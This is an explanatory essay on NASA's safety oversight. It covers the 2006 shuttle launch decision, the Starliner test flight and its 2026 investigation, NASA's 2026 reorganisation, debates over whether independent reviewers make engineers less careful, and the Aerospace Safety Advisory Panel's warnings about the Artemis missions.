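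Griffin accepted that he might lose the vehicle. He argued that a long delay would crowd the remaining station flights into the time before the shuttles retired in 2010 and put more pressure on later launches. His argument was partly about schedule, and the Columbia board had distrusted that kind of reasoning, although Griffin meant it to avoid schedule pressure later.

NASA also could not be sure that a crew would survive the loss of its shuttle. The backup plan was for the crew to stay on the station until a second shuttle could rescue them. This reduced the danger, but NASA had never tried it. The station would have had to support nine people while they waited, and the second shuttle would have launched on a tank with the same kind of ramps that had just crippled the first. An inspection could also miss foam damage.

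Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely 13 days later. Like the shuttle's earlier safe returns, this one is almost no evidence of whether Griffin or his advisers had judged the ramps better, because a safe flight would have been 95 percent likely even if the chance of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 20.

In October 2002, O'Connor questioned the case for flying after a foam loss, and managers satisfied him by changing a label. In 2006, he and Scolese kept their objection, NASA made it public, and the administrator who overruled them took responsibility by name. NASA handled this disagreement considerably better. But even two technical authorities who agreed with each other could not stop a launch that the administrator wanted. Their authority came from him, so he could overrule them without breaking any rule.

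### Starliner's crewed test flight

After the shuttles retired, NASA bought rides to the space station instead of owning the vehicles. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. It wanted two different capsules so that it could still fly if one was grounded. SpaceX first carried a crew in 2020. A coding error kept Boeing's capsule, Starliner, from reaching the station on its first uncrewed flight in 2019, and three thrusters failed on its second in 2022, according to Aerospace America.

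Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the temperatures at which Boeing had proved they would work. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026), a detailed account of the later investigation, reports that the investigators thought this decision had misrepresented how severe the risk was.

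Starliner launched on June 5, 2024, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed. The capsule could no longer move forward and had less control over where it pointed. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. The investigators approved of the decision to continue docking, because backing away or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster trouble worse. WOGX's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) quotes NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, as saying later, "We almost did have a really terrible day."

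Starliner's flight was supposed to last 8 to 14 days, but it stayed in space for 93 days while engineers fired its thrusters in orbit and tested others on the ground in New Mexico. After these tests, NASA decided to bring it back without the astronauts, who returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

Starliner landed intact in September 2024, but a thruster on the crew capsule failed on the way down, leaving only one that could control movement in the same direction. If that one had also failed, a crew on board would have died. A crew would apparently have survived this descent, but NASA had been right to doubt that it understood the vehicle. Well after the landing, engineers still did not know the root cause of the thruster failures.

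### The investigation published in February 2026

NASA chartered a Program Investigation Team in February 2025. The team finished its report in November, and NASA released it on February 19, 2026. Jared Isaacman, who had become administrator in December, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware.

The team named three root causes. NASA's hands-off approach at the start of the commercial crew program left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft. Boeing did not do enough systems engineering during the design, so the thrusters operated outside the range it had qualified them for. The program's goal of having two successful providers led people to accept more risk.

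The first of these is a serious problem for technical authority. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes Isaacman as saying that NASA lacked the knowledge "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". A technical authority can refuse to sign if the evidence is poor, but an official who relies on the contractor for most of the data may not recognise that it is poor. An official who refuses to sign whenever something is uncertain will not keep the job for long in a program that buys its vehicles from contractors.

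The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, for the sections on how people worked together. Interviewees described shouting, unprofessional conduct and presentations that felt more like lobbying than analysis. One compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some thought NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia board had criticised the same reversal of the burden of proof 21 years before the flight.

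A right to dissent formally may not have helped much in these meetings. NASA designed the process for disagreements with a decision or action, and for weeks the central decision, how to bring the crew home, remained open. It is also harder to formally appeal a tone of voice or an optimistic chart than a bad decision. The mission managers published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case the decision was made there. Engineers said they did not have enough time to evaluate the data between meetings.

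The pressure had built up before the launch. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the program was within six months of a planned launch date. The repeated short delays resemble those before the shuttle's return to flight after Columbia, for which NASA set 15 successive dates.

But the cautious side won the argument over the crew's return, and crew safety remained the main subject of discussion. The investigation is evidence that NASA still made dissent unpleasant and had accepted thruster risks it did not understand, but not that the dissenters were powerless.

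#### Who was investigating whom

NASA called the team independent, but the agency chartered it, received its report and decided when to publish. Janet Petro, the acting administrator when the work began, normally directed the Kennedy Space Center, home to the commercial crew program. The published version is more than 300 pages long, and large parts of its technical sections are blacked out, some at Boeing's direction. The redactions made it harder for outsiders to check the explanation of the thruster failures.

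NASA's top leadership had changed since the flight, which gave Isaacman more freedom to criticise and a reason to be less protective of the agency's record than Bill Nelson, the administrator in 2024, might have been. Isaacman said the failures of leadership went "right up to the administrator of NASA". The report's harsh account of NASA's own conduct is a better sign of independence than the team's name, but readers still have to take its technical findings partly on trust.

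#### The late mishap classification

NASA classified the flight as a mishap only when it released the report, not in 2024. It chose Type A, the most serious class, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. An event can qualify as Type A if it costs at least $2 million or if a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. Isaacman said the cost was 100 times the threshold, which would be about $200 million.

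The label matters because it triggers an independent investigation and puts the event into the databases NASA uses to learn from accidents. NASA had declared a "high visibility close call" after Starliner's first uncrewed flight, but it made no such declaration when two astronauts temporarily lost much of their control over the capsule.

At a public meeting in December 2025, members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said that the omission had confused people about who had the authority to decide. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, thought a prompt declaration after docking would have "dramatically improved" communication about the crew's return. The panel's chair, Susan Helms, stressed that the classification brings in investigators from outside the teams involved, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

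Isaacman accepted the finished report as the investigation that a Type A mishap requires. That investigation had begun about eight months after the thrusters failed, so people had to reconstruct their disagreements from memory. The case resembles the dispute over foam in October 2002. Deciding what counts as an anomaly is the only function on the Columbia board's list that NASA's rules do not now assign to a technical authority by name.

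### The reorganisation of May 2026

On May 22, 2026, three months after releasing the Starliner report, Isaacman changed the top of both chains of authority. The heads of the mission directorates now report directly to him. Kshatriya remained associate administrator, with the center directors reporting to him, and also became chief engineer.

NASA presented this as a way to deliver missions faster and remove bureaucracy. It said combining the two posts would strengthen the agency's "technical backbone" and ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". This argument has some merit. The chief engineer used to have to persuade center directors, who control most of NASA's engineers, and can now give them orders. The mission directorates no longer report to the same person as the chief engineer, so the official at the top of the engineering chain has less reason to defend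 their launch dates. Kshatriya also knows human spaceflight well from working as a flight director in Mission Control.

Scott Pace, a space policy scholar and former senior NASA official under Griffin, said the plan "looks reasonable and reflects many past lessons learned". SpacePolicyOnline quoted him in *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) on the day of the announcement, before anyone had seen how the new structure worked.

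One reason for concern is that the associate administrator also has duties involving cost and schedule. Under the program management rules, that official decides whether programs and the largest projects may move to the next phase, and by approving them commits the money they need. The official also approves how confident NASA must be that a project will meet its cost and schedule. Unless NASA reassigns these duties, its highest engineering authority below the administrator will answer for cost and schedule, which a technical authority is not supposed to do.

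Combining the posts also removes a level of appeal, because an engineering dispute that the chief engineer and the head of a mission directorate cannot settle now goes straight to the administrator, Jared Isaacman. He would be judging an objection to a program whose head reports to him and whose success he has promised.

The independence of the safety authority may suffer too. The chief of safety receives authority through the associate administrator, who is now also the chief engineer. In 2006, Scolese and O'Connor could object as officials from separate offices. A chief of safety who disagreed with the chief engineer about a launch today would be opposing the person who had delegated the authority to object. The chief engineer also directs the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, so a program's critics might seek a second opinion from an organisation run by the official who had approved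 the program's budget.

Technical authority at the centers depends on who runs them. The reorganisation made Brian Hughes director of the Kennedy Space Center, where NASA launches its crews. He comes from Florida politics and has no background in aerospace. The rules let a director leave engineering judgments to the center's engineering and safety leaders, and many good directors would do so. But Hughes has a say in appointing those leaders, and would have to decide whether to back them if they opposed a launch.

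These concerns come from reading the organisation chart together with written rules that predate it, and they do not show that the new arrangement has led to a bad decision. NASA could address several of the concerns by giving the phase decisions to someone else or by having the administrator delegate safety authority directly.

A new edition of the rules would be the natural place to do that. According to NASA's list of policy documents, the agency was already preparing one and had extended its interim version only to January 31, 2026. But in July 2026, the *NODIS Library*, NASA's online collection of directives, carried a notice that NASA had paused all revisions during a comprehensive review, except in urgent cases. The earlier directives remain in effect until the review ends, including the rule that makes the associate administrator the decision authority for programs.

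## Whether a separate safety authority weakens engineers' responsibility

Opponents of a separate safety authority predict that engineers will take less care if someone else certifies their work as safe.

The invented example of the slow fuel valve shows how that could happen even if everyone involved is honest and good at their job. Suppose the engineer who tests the valve knows that a separate authority must approve it. The engineer records the closing time of 70 milliseconds and moves on to the next part, because someone else now decides whether 70 is safe. The authority first learns of the problem from the finished report, and by then technicians may have built the valve into the engine. The reviewer may never have worked on valves, and so doesn't know to ask about the scraping noise that the engineer heard during the test but left out of the report.

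Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the Navy's Naval Reactors program, told Congress in 1961 that responsibility could "only reside and inhere in a single individual", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Caught in the Leadership Paradox*. In his view, sharing it with others did not reduce one's own portion. In *Doing a Job*, a 1982 speech at Columbia University, he complained that personal responsibility was declining in large organisations that spread it broadly. If nobody could identify the responsible individual when something went wrong, he said, "no one has really been responsible". Acquisition Talk's *Rickover’s concept of accountability differs from GAO* (2019), a blog post on defence procurement, contrasts this with the usual practice today, in which officials count the documents showing that they followed standard procedures.

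Rickover was describing people's duty, so his view doesn't support the prediction that engineers will work less hard if they have a reviewer. An engineer who fully accepted his view would work just as hard with a reviewer as without one. Rickover also ran a technical authority, so he evidently thought personal responsibility and separate authority could coexist.

NASA's leaders were also concerned about who was responsible for what. When Administrator Michael Griffin replaced the warrants, authority over a requirement passed to the organisation responsible for that technical field, including engineers who worked on the projects. In April 2006 Griffin told NASA executives by email that program managers were accountable for managing their programs' risks. He wrote again in May because some people outside the programs believed they owned every requirement. He said they could argue against a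 program's choices about performance, but the program's managers had the final say unless the administrator's office overruled them, which would be "a big deal".

However, Griffin did not return the safety requirements to program managers. A safety authority can be separate from the managers who control the budget and schedule, from the engineers who do the work, or from both. The objection about responsibility is mainly about separation from the engineers, while the Columbia investigators cared most about separation from the managers.

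### What happened when the shuttle program judged itself

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called it "crucial" to separate program managers, who must consider cost and schedule, from the people who own technical requirements and grant waivers. Its main evidence was the shuttle program, which had judged its own waivers. The program tolerated foam strikes for more than 20 years, so being responsible for a risk is not enough to make people careful.

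NASA had also removed many outside checks in the years before the accident, cutting mandatory government inspections of the shuttle by more than half. This left fewer people to make a second or third check. The board concluded that the cuts had weakened NASA's ability to catch small errors. If the checks had been making workers careless, removing them should have helped.

This was an imperfect test of the objection because NASA was losing experienced staff and handing work to a contractor at the same time. The headquarters safety office also kept signing each shuttle's readiness certificate, so workers could still believe that somebody else had checked. A safety office that signs certificates but has little power might encourage people to rely on it while catching few problems itself.

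### How much carelessness a reviewer can offset

The two sides disagree partly about quantities, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows which ones matter.

Suppose a design contains 1,000 faults. The engineers catch 90 percent of them, and an independent reviewer catches 80 percent of the remaining 100, so 20 faults escape. If the engineers relax because they know a reviewer will check their work, and catch only 50 percent, they leave 500 faults. The reviewer again catches 80 percent, so 100 escape, the same number as with careful engineers and no reviewer.

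More generally, let m₀ be the share of faults that engineers miss when they work alone, m the share they miss when they know a reviewer will follow, and r the share of the remaining faults that the reviewer catches. The share that escapes is m₀ without a reviewer and m(1 − r) with one. These are equal when m = m₀/(1 − r). If engineers working alone would catch 90 percent of faults (m₀ = 0.1), the two shares are equal at the following values.

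| Share of remaining faults the reviewer catches | Share the engineers must still catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

A good reviewer can make up for a lot of carelessness by engineers. But if the reviewer catches only a fifth of the faults the engineers miss, a small drop in the engineers' own catch rate, from 90 to 87.5 percent, cancels the whole benefit. The worst case is when everyone believes a weak reviewer is strong.

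#### When both miss the same faults

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch any fault the engineers miss, but people with the same training and data tend to overlook the same things. Computers can share a weakness too. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course 39 seconds into its flight and broke up because its main guidance computer and the backup ran the same software, which failed in both for the same reason.

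Suppose 60 of the 1,000 faults are invisible to both the engineers and the reviewer, perhaps because both use the same mistaken formula. Careful engineers still miss 100 faults, including these 60. The reviewer catches 32 of the other 40, so 68 escape instead of 20. Managers might test this reviewer with ordinary faults and measure a catch rate of 80 percent, but the reviewer catches only 32 percent of the faults careful engineers miss.

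The engineers also have to catch more of the faults to break even, 74 percent instead of 50 percent in this example. If h is the share of faults hidden from both, the engineers' miss rate at break-even is h + (m₀ − h)/(1 − r), or 26 percent.

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind would not solve this, because 60 faults would still escape no matter how many reviewers used the mistaken formula. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's online archive, explains that adding backups cannot push the total chance of failure below the chance of a single event that disables them all.

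When engineers become careless, the reviewer has 500 faults to find instead of 100. Some of the extra faults will be easy to spot. But if the extra work lowered the catch rate from 80 to 70 percent, 150 faults would escape. The organisation would have been safer with careful engineers and no reviewer, because only 100 faults would have escaped.

#### How much people would relax

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modeled mathematically how much people relax when others are also checking for errors. In the model, each member of a team decides how hard to look, weighing the effort against a penalty that everyone suffers if an error gets past the whole team. Adding a member always makes the others less careful, because an error they miss is less likely to get past everyone else. Whether the team becomes better at catching errors depends on how quickly the effort of checking rises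 as people become more thorough.

Suppose a person working alone would miss 10 percent of errors, and each time people halve their miss rate, any further improvement takes four times as much effort. With an identical partner, each person would miss about 22 percent, and together they would miss 4.6 percent. That is less than half of what one person would miss alone, but far more than the 1 percent expected if both had stayed as careful as they would be alone. If further improvement takes only twice as much effort, the pair would miss exactly 10 percent, the same as one person working alone.

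Cheng had no data on which case is closer to real life. The model also gives everyone the same job and the same penalty, but a designer may feel responsible for a product in a way that a reviewer doesn't.

### Sagan on safeguards that backfire

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, has studied how safety precautions can fail in real organisations. His *Limits of Safety* uses US national security archives to examine the safety of nuclear weapons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan responded in 2004 with *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which describes three ways extra protection can make a system less safe, though he did not recommend against adding guards. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes long passages from the paper.

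An added safeguard can cause a disaster. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a flight, and 1 in 10 failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of losing the plane is about 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four, because each extra engine adds another chance of an explosion. Real engines are far more reliable, but Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777. A safety office can do similar harm by reassuring people with a wrong answer, as NASA's may have done with its faulty estimate of the foam risk in October 2002.

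The second problem, which Sagan called "social shirking", is close to the objection about engineers. Unlike backup machines, people are aware of their colleagues and may leave work to them. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, he gave an example from August 2007, when Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed that someone else would. The plane sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the guards who normally protect nuclear weapons.

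The third problem is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. Sagan cited research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. He explained the Challenger launch in the same way. Each booster joint had two O-rings. When a NASA official reminded four senior managers at Morton Thiokol about the second ring, they dropped their support for a delay, and nobody considered that the cold could stiffen both rings.

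This reading explains what the managers said about the backup, but it doesn't rule out schedule pressure or Diane Vaughan's explanation that NASA had come to accept O-ring damage as normal. Pressure to launch would also give a manager a reason to believe the backup would work. The case concerns trust in a backup part, so it is only indirect evidence about trust in a safety office.

#### Bunn's reply

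Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted Sagan's warning but showed how much his shirking model depended on one assumption. Sagan assumed that a lone guard was 75 percent effective and that each added guard made every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Under that assumption, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84 percent, and useless with six.

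Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points. The force's effectiveness then peaked at about 92 percent with five guards and declined slowly as more were added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rose to nearly 100 percent and stayed there well beyond 15 guards. He thought multiplying was more realistic because many facilities around the world use large guard forces.

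Adding people can also make each person more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose, and Bunn suggested they might stay and fight if the force were larger. Similarly, an engineer who expects a manager to ignore a warning has little reason to investigate the problem thoroughly, but might try harder if a safety authority had the power to act on the warning.

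Bunn found no public data on how strong any of these effects were. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* later used Sagan's ideas to build a computer simulation of a security force. In the simulation, extra guards backfired because of enemy infiltrators. Shirking made the force less efficient and worsened the infiltrators' effect, but didn't cause the backfiring itself. The simulation tested whether Sagan's reasoning was consistent, not whether real guards behave that way.

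The paper also cites psychology experiments on the "bystander effect", in which people are less likely to act when they think others will. Those experiments support the general idea of shirking, but engineers, unlike most bystanders, have assigned tasks, report to a manager and put their names on their drawings.

Bunn wanted facilities to measure the effect in mock attacks, and wanted independent teams to design them because guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirked. An engineering organisation could do something similar by planting known faults in a design and telling only some of its engineers that a reviewer would check their work. This would measure the drop in care, which is needed for the break-even calculation.

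### Boeing's realignment after the 737 MAX crashes

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. In 2019, after a five-month internal review, Boeing's board called for the company's engineering teams to report directly to the chief engineer, according to AVweb's *Boeing Forms New Safety Committee*. Critics had complained that sales and marketing had too much influence over a company once led by engineering.

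The board also recommended a new safety organisation to review products, investigate complaints of undue pressure, and oversee the Boeing employees who do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration. Boeing set up this separate organisation at about the same time as it gave its line engineers a separate chain of command, so it is hard to tell what effect either change had.

By 2026, Boeing's safety organisation had a little over 1,200 people. Its head, Don Ruhmann, told Hofacker in *Q&A with Don Ruhmann, Boeing's Chief Aerospace Safety Officer* that all the safety engineers belonged to his team and that they led the safety analysis needed to certify an aircraft. The objection applies to this kind of arrangement, since the designers could come to see safety analysis as his team's job.

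Ruhmann wanted his engineers involved while a technology was still in development. If they found a problem only after production began, he said, the company would have to redesign the product at much greater expense. Engineers involved early would get information sooner and gain working knowledge of the technology, but they may also find it harder to reject a design they helped to shape.

The results so far don't settle the question. In 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence on whether design engineers should report to the chief engineer. Ruhmann acknowledged that several independent reviews after the crashes and the blowout had suggested changes. He offered mainly anecdotes about the company's culture, such as new employees promising in a training class to speak up about badly drilled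 holes, and said progress was hard to measure.

### Ways to keep both responsibility and separation

One approach is to make designers prove that their work is safe. At Naval Reactors, contractors send the government formal written recommendations that other experts have reviewed. Contractors are supposed to base their recommendations on technical need, without influence from headquarters, so that it stays clear who is proposing and who is deciding. The designer of the slow valve would have to explain why 70 milliseconds was safe before anyone else considered the question. The explanation could become a sales pitch, or paperwork meant to protect its author. The Columbia board found that NASA's processes produced huge amounts of data and "unwarranted consensus".

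Letting a reviewer refuse a design but not fix it could also preserve more of an engineer's incentive to avoid mistakes. In Cheng's model, people relax because a colleague's work spares them the penalty for their own mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of an engineer's mistakes and quietly corrects them. The engineer is then penalized for only one mistake in five, so the incentive to avoid mistakes falls by 80 percent. Now suppose the reviewer sends the work back instead, and explaining and redoing it is half as bad as the full penalty. The expected penalty for a mistake is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5), or 60 percent of what it would be without a reviewer, so the incentive falls by only 40 percent.

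But engineers who suffer for every fault a reviewer finds have a reason to hide faults, much as the managers of the shuttle's external tank found a way to avoid asking for waivers. A reviewer's right to refuse therefore works best if the reviewer can see the test data without waiting for the designer to send it.

Staff can also rotate between designing and reviewing. Naval Reactors regularly moves key headquarters staff into field positions so that they stay familiar with operations and maintenance. Someone who had spent two years building valves would know what to ask about a slow valve. But reviewers who expect to return to a project may not want to anger its managers, and people who have all done the same jobs may overlook the same problems.

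An organisation can go further and give the authority to the people who lead the design. *Technical Authority*, an article from the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, lists platform design managers and chief systems engineers among the Navy's technical warrant holders. This arrangement keeps responsibility with the people who know the design, and can still protect them from a program's budget pressures. It offers less protection against an engineer's attachment to their own design, so somebody else still needs to check the work.

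Griffin's 2006 email described a different safeguard against people relying on one another's signatures. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the program manager would certify that the vehicle met them, and the safety office would certify that the manager had complied. Because each certified something different, none could reasonably assume that another had already checked the same thing. But the safety office's certification depended heavily on the manager's, and nobody below the administrator had to certify that the vehicle as a whole was safe to fly.

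## The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel since 2003

Two months after the old panel resigned, NASA Administrator Sean O'Keefe signed a charter for a new one and appointed nine members. Flight International reported that none was a current or former NASA employee. The members included the heads of safety at DuPont, Alcoa and Delta Air Lines, a former Air Force chief of safety, and Steven Wallace, who had served on the Columbia board. Another member, Walter Cantrell, had also served on the old panel, and he soon took a job at NASA as its first technical authority.

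The panel's charter changed less than its membership. Under the new charter, reprinted in SpaceRef's *NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Committee Charter 18 November 2003* (2003), NASA still supplied the panel's staff and budget and could still give some of the seats to its own employees. Members now served two-year terms, for at most six years, whereas an earlier charter had given them six-year terms. This made it easier for an administrator to drop a critic. The panel had to report every quarter instead of every year, and immediately if a finding was urgent, but its reports went to the administrator.

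At the new panel's first public meeting, in January 2004, its chair, Joseph Dyer, said O'Keefe wanted the members to find out whether NASA did what it said it did and to watch for slow erosion of safety rules. O'Keefe had promised them access to whatever they needed. Dyer thought their independence rested mainly on their integrity and reputations, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report* (2004). The members already doubted that eight people meeting four times a year could check NASA's work on the Columbia recommendations once the Return to Flight Task Group disbanded.

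### What Congress added in 2005

The NASA Authorization Act of 2005 required the panel to report annually to Congress as well as to the administrator, so its access to Congress did not depend on the administrator's goodwill. According to NASA's web page *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, the report had to examine whether NASA was complying with the Columbia board's recommendations and how the agency's management and culture affected safety.

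The panel still has no power to make decisions, including to stop a flight, and the administrator still appoints its members and the official who approves its agendas. Under NASA's current charter for the panel, members again serve six-year terms. The budget is $700,000 a year, which covers up to two NASA staff. The $555,000 in the 2003 charter would be worth more than $900,000 at today's prices, so the panel has less to spend in real terms than it did then.

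### How the panel works

The members visit NASA's centers, watch managers make decisions, and talk to employees, contractors and astronauts. In every conversation they ask how NASA discusses and settles questions of risk. They do not normally do detailed technical analysis, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). They meet in public about once a quarter, and they give each formal recommendation a number that begins with the year. The annual report lists the open recommendations and those the panel closed during the year.

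Recommendation 2021-05-01 is an example of how slow this process can be. The panel asked NASA for a strategy covering at least 20 years, including general criteria for "make, manage, or buy" decisions. NASA can build a spacecraft itself, manage a contractor that builds one, or buy rides from a company that owns the vehicle. The choice affects how much NASA's engineers know about the spacecraft when they judge whether it is safe.

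In January 2025, three years after asking for criteria, the panel reported "substantial progress" and said it wanted NASA to put the work into practice that year. In February 2026 it made a related recommendation, that NASA's contracts give the agency enough oversight to match its responsibility for risk. According to NASA, Administrator Jared Isaacman replied that the agency was already rethinking when to build, buy or pay for a service.

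Faster action would not have saved the Starliner test flight, because NASA had signed its contract with Boeing in 2014. But it might have affected the contract for a second Moon lander, which NASA awarded to Blue Origin in 2023.

The panel's reliance on conversations also has a weakness, because much of its information about NASA's culture comes from senior people. In its January 2025 report, the panel wrote that overt retaliation against anyone who raised a safety concern was "exceedingly unlikely" at NASA and that it had heard of none. The Starliner investigators, who questioned people at every level, described a much worse culture in the year the report covered, although the shouting they heard about is not the same as retaliation.

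### The warnings about Artemis III

Artemis is NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, where nobody has landed since 1972. Until February 2026, NASA planned to make the first landing on the third mission, Artemis III. Astronauts would ride to lunar orbit in a capsule called Orion, then land near the Moon's south pole in a craft that SpaceX was developing from its Starship rocket.

The panel objected that the mission would attempt too many things for the first time. Nobody had refuelled a spacecraft in orbit with super-cold propellant on the scale the lander needed, docked Orion with the lander, used the new spacesuits on the Moon, or landed people at its pole. If a mission had eight such firsts, each with a 95 percent chance of going well, the chance of all eight going well would be about 66 percent. Spreading them over several flights does not make any of them easier, but it lets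 astronauts discover a docking fault in Earth orbit, where they are close to home, and lets engineers fix it before anyone's life depends on the lander.

The panel first raised the problem in its report for 2023. In its report for 2024, it said the risk of the Artemis 3 landing plan "may be too high", according to David's Space.com article *Risks with current Artemis 3 moon landing plan 'may be too high'*. In September 2025 it concluded that the lander was "years late". On December 19, just after Isaacman took over NASA, the members said publicly that they would recommend re-examining the mission's objectives and perhaps its whole design, according to SpaceNews' *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*.

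NASA released the panel's report for 2025 on February 25, 2026. The members wrote that Artemis III as planned "cannot be accomplished with appropriate margins of safety", according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. They thought SpaceX probably would not have the lander ready within the next few years. They also doubted that such a tall, narrow vehicle could land safely on rough, poorly lit ground, as SpacePolicyOnline reported in *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*.

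This was blunter than anything the old panel wrote in its last reports. But like the old panel, the new one was more worried about later flights than about the next one. It expressed confidence in NASA's preparations for Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 and brought them home safely.

### Whether the panel caused the change

On February 27, two days after the report came out, Isaacman announced that Artemis III would fly in Earth orbit in 2027 instead of going to the Moon. Its crew would practise docking with one or both of the landers under development. The first landing would move to Artemis IV, still in 2028.

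NASA may not have been giving in to the panel, although the timing makes it look that way. Isaacman said the changes addressed points in the report, but "I can't say we actually collaborated on it", because he thought they were fairly obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays*. He also said NASA had been discussing the plan with industry for several weeks, and officials described it as an old idea inside the agency. They said an executive order President Trump signed in December and extra money from Congress now allowed them to act on it, according to *NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program*.

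NASA had other reasons for the change. Its Moon rocket was flying only about once every three years, and Isaacman thought the launch teams would lose their skills at that rate. SpaceX's lander needs refuelling to reach the Moon but not to meet a capsule in Earth orbit, so NASA could fly a useful mission even if refuelling was late. The new mission also had a precedent in Apollo 9, which tested the Apollo lander in Earth orbit four months before the first landing.

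The published report therefore came too late to have prompted the plan, but the panel had announced the recommendation ten weeks earlier, and its members had been making the argument for about two years. The recommendation could have influenced the people who drew up the new plan, or made the change easier to defend. Outsiders cannot tell how much it mattered without records of the internal discussions.

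The panel's earlier warnings were evidently not enough on their own to persuade NASA to add a test flight. NASA acted when it had a new administrator who wanted one for his own reasons. The panel deserves credit for identifying the problem early, but the evidence that it solved the problem is weak.

### Artemis IV

Most of the planned firsts remained after the landing was moved to a later mission. On October 22, 2026, the panel said it would soon open a recommendation to re-examine Artemis IV. The wording was almost the same as for Artemis III, but the panel also asked for a detailed plan of testing and data collection for every test objective, including those of the companies' uncrewed flights (Smith, 2026, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*).

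Panel member Charlie Precourt said NASA had told the panel that fuelling the lander would take 22 launches. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied online that the number was six to eight. In March, NASA's inspector general had reported an estimate of 10 to 20 tanker flights, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026). At about one launch a week, 22 launches would take five months and eight would take less than two. Propellant in orbit slowly boils away in the meantime. A failed tanker flight would mainly cause a delay, because no crew would be aboard, but NASA has little time to spare to land in 2028.

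Precourt was also concerned that NASA requires only one uncrewed landing, followed by an engine restart. The test lander does not have to return to lunar orbit, although the astronauts will depend on their lander to do so. Even a perfect landing would be weak evidence that the next one would be safe.

The inspector general, who has auditors and does not depend on the panel's briefings, had reached similar conclusions about the landers. The March audit found gaps in NASA's testing and warned that the 171-foot (52-metre) Starship might tip over. It also noted that astronauts would have no other way back into the cabin if the lander's elevator broke, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. NASA could not rescue a crew stranded on the Moon.

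Isaacman wants to land astronauts before Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands its own. That deadline has far more political weight than the space station deadline that shuttle managers faced before Columbia's loss. On October 23, the day after the panel's meeting, NASA said its adjustments had improved the chances of a 2028 landing. The agency said it would choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers once testing showed an obvious winner (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026).

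### The case against the panel

The space writer Robert Zimmerman wants NASA to stop funding the panel. In *NASA’s corrupt Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, he argues that its members have drifted from specific hazards into management strategy, where they always recommend more control for NASA. He says they were hard on SpaceX for years and easy on Boeing, although SpaceX delivered a working capsule and Boeing did not.

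Congress told the panel to examine management and culture, so this is partly a complaint about the 2005 law. But members who do little technical analysis are unlikely to find the specific component that will fail. Zimmerman also has a point about contracts, because SpaceX succeeded under the same kind of fixed-price deal as Boeing, and the deal alone therefore cannot explain Starliner's problems. The case for more oversight is that NASA cannot know in advance which company will struggle, so it needs its own engineers close enough to the work to notice.

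Others worry that this kind of caution delays flights for no benefit. One of Zimmerman's readers pointed out that the Apollo lander was not ready until about six months before the first landing, and asked why SpaceX should have to be ready years ahead. However, astronauts flew the Apollo lander in Earth orbit and then in lunar orbit before anyone landed in it. NASA has now added the Earth-orbit test to Artemis, but not the lunar-orbit test.

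There is little sign so far that the panel has slowed Artemis. NASA added a flight and kept its 2028 landing date, although it may not meet that date. Following the new recommendation could well cause a delay, for example if NASA decided the test lander had to fly back to orbit.

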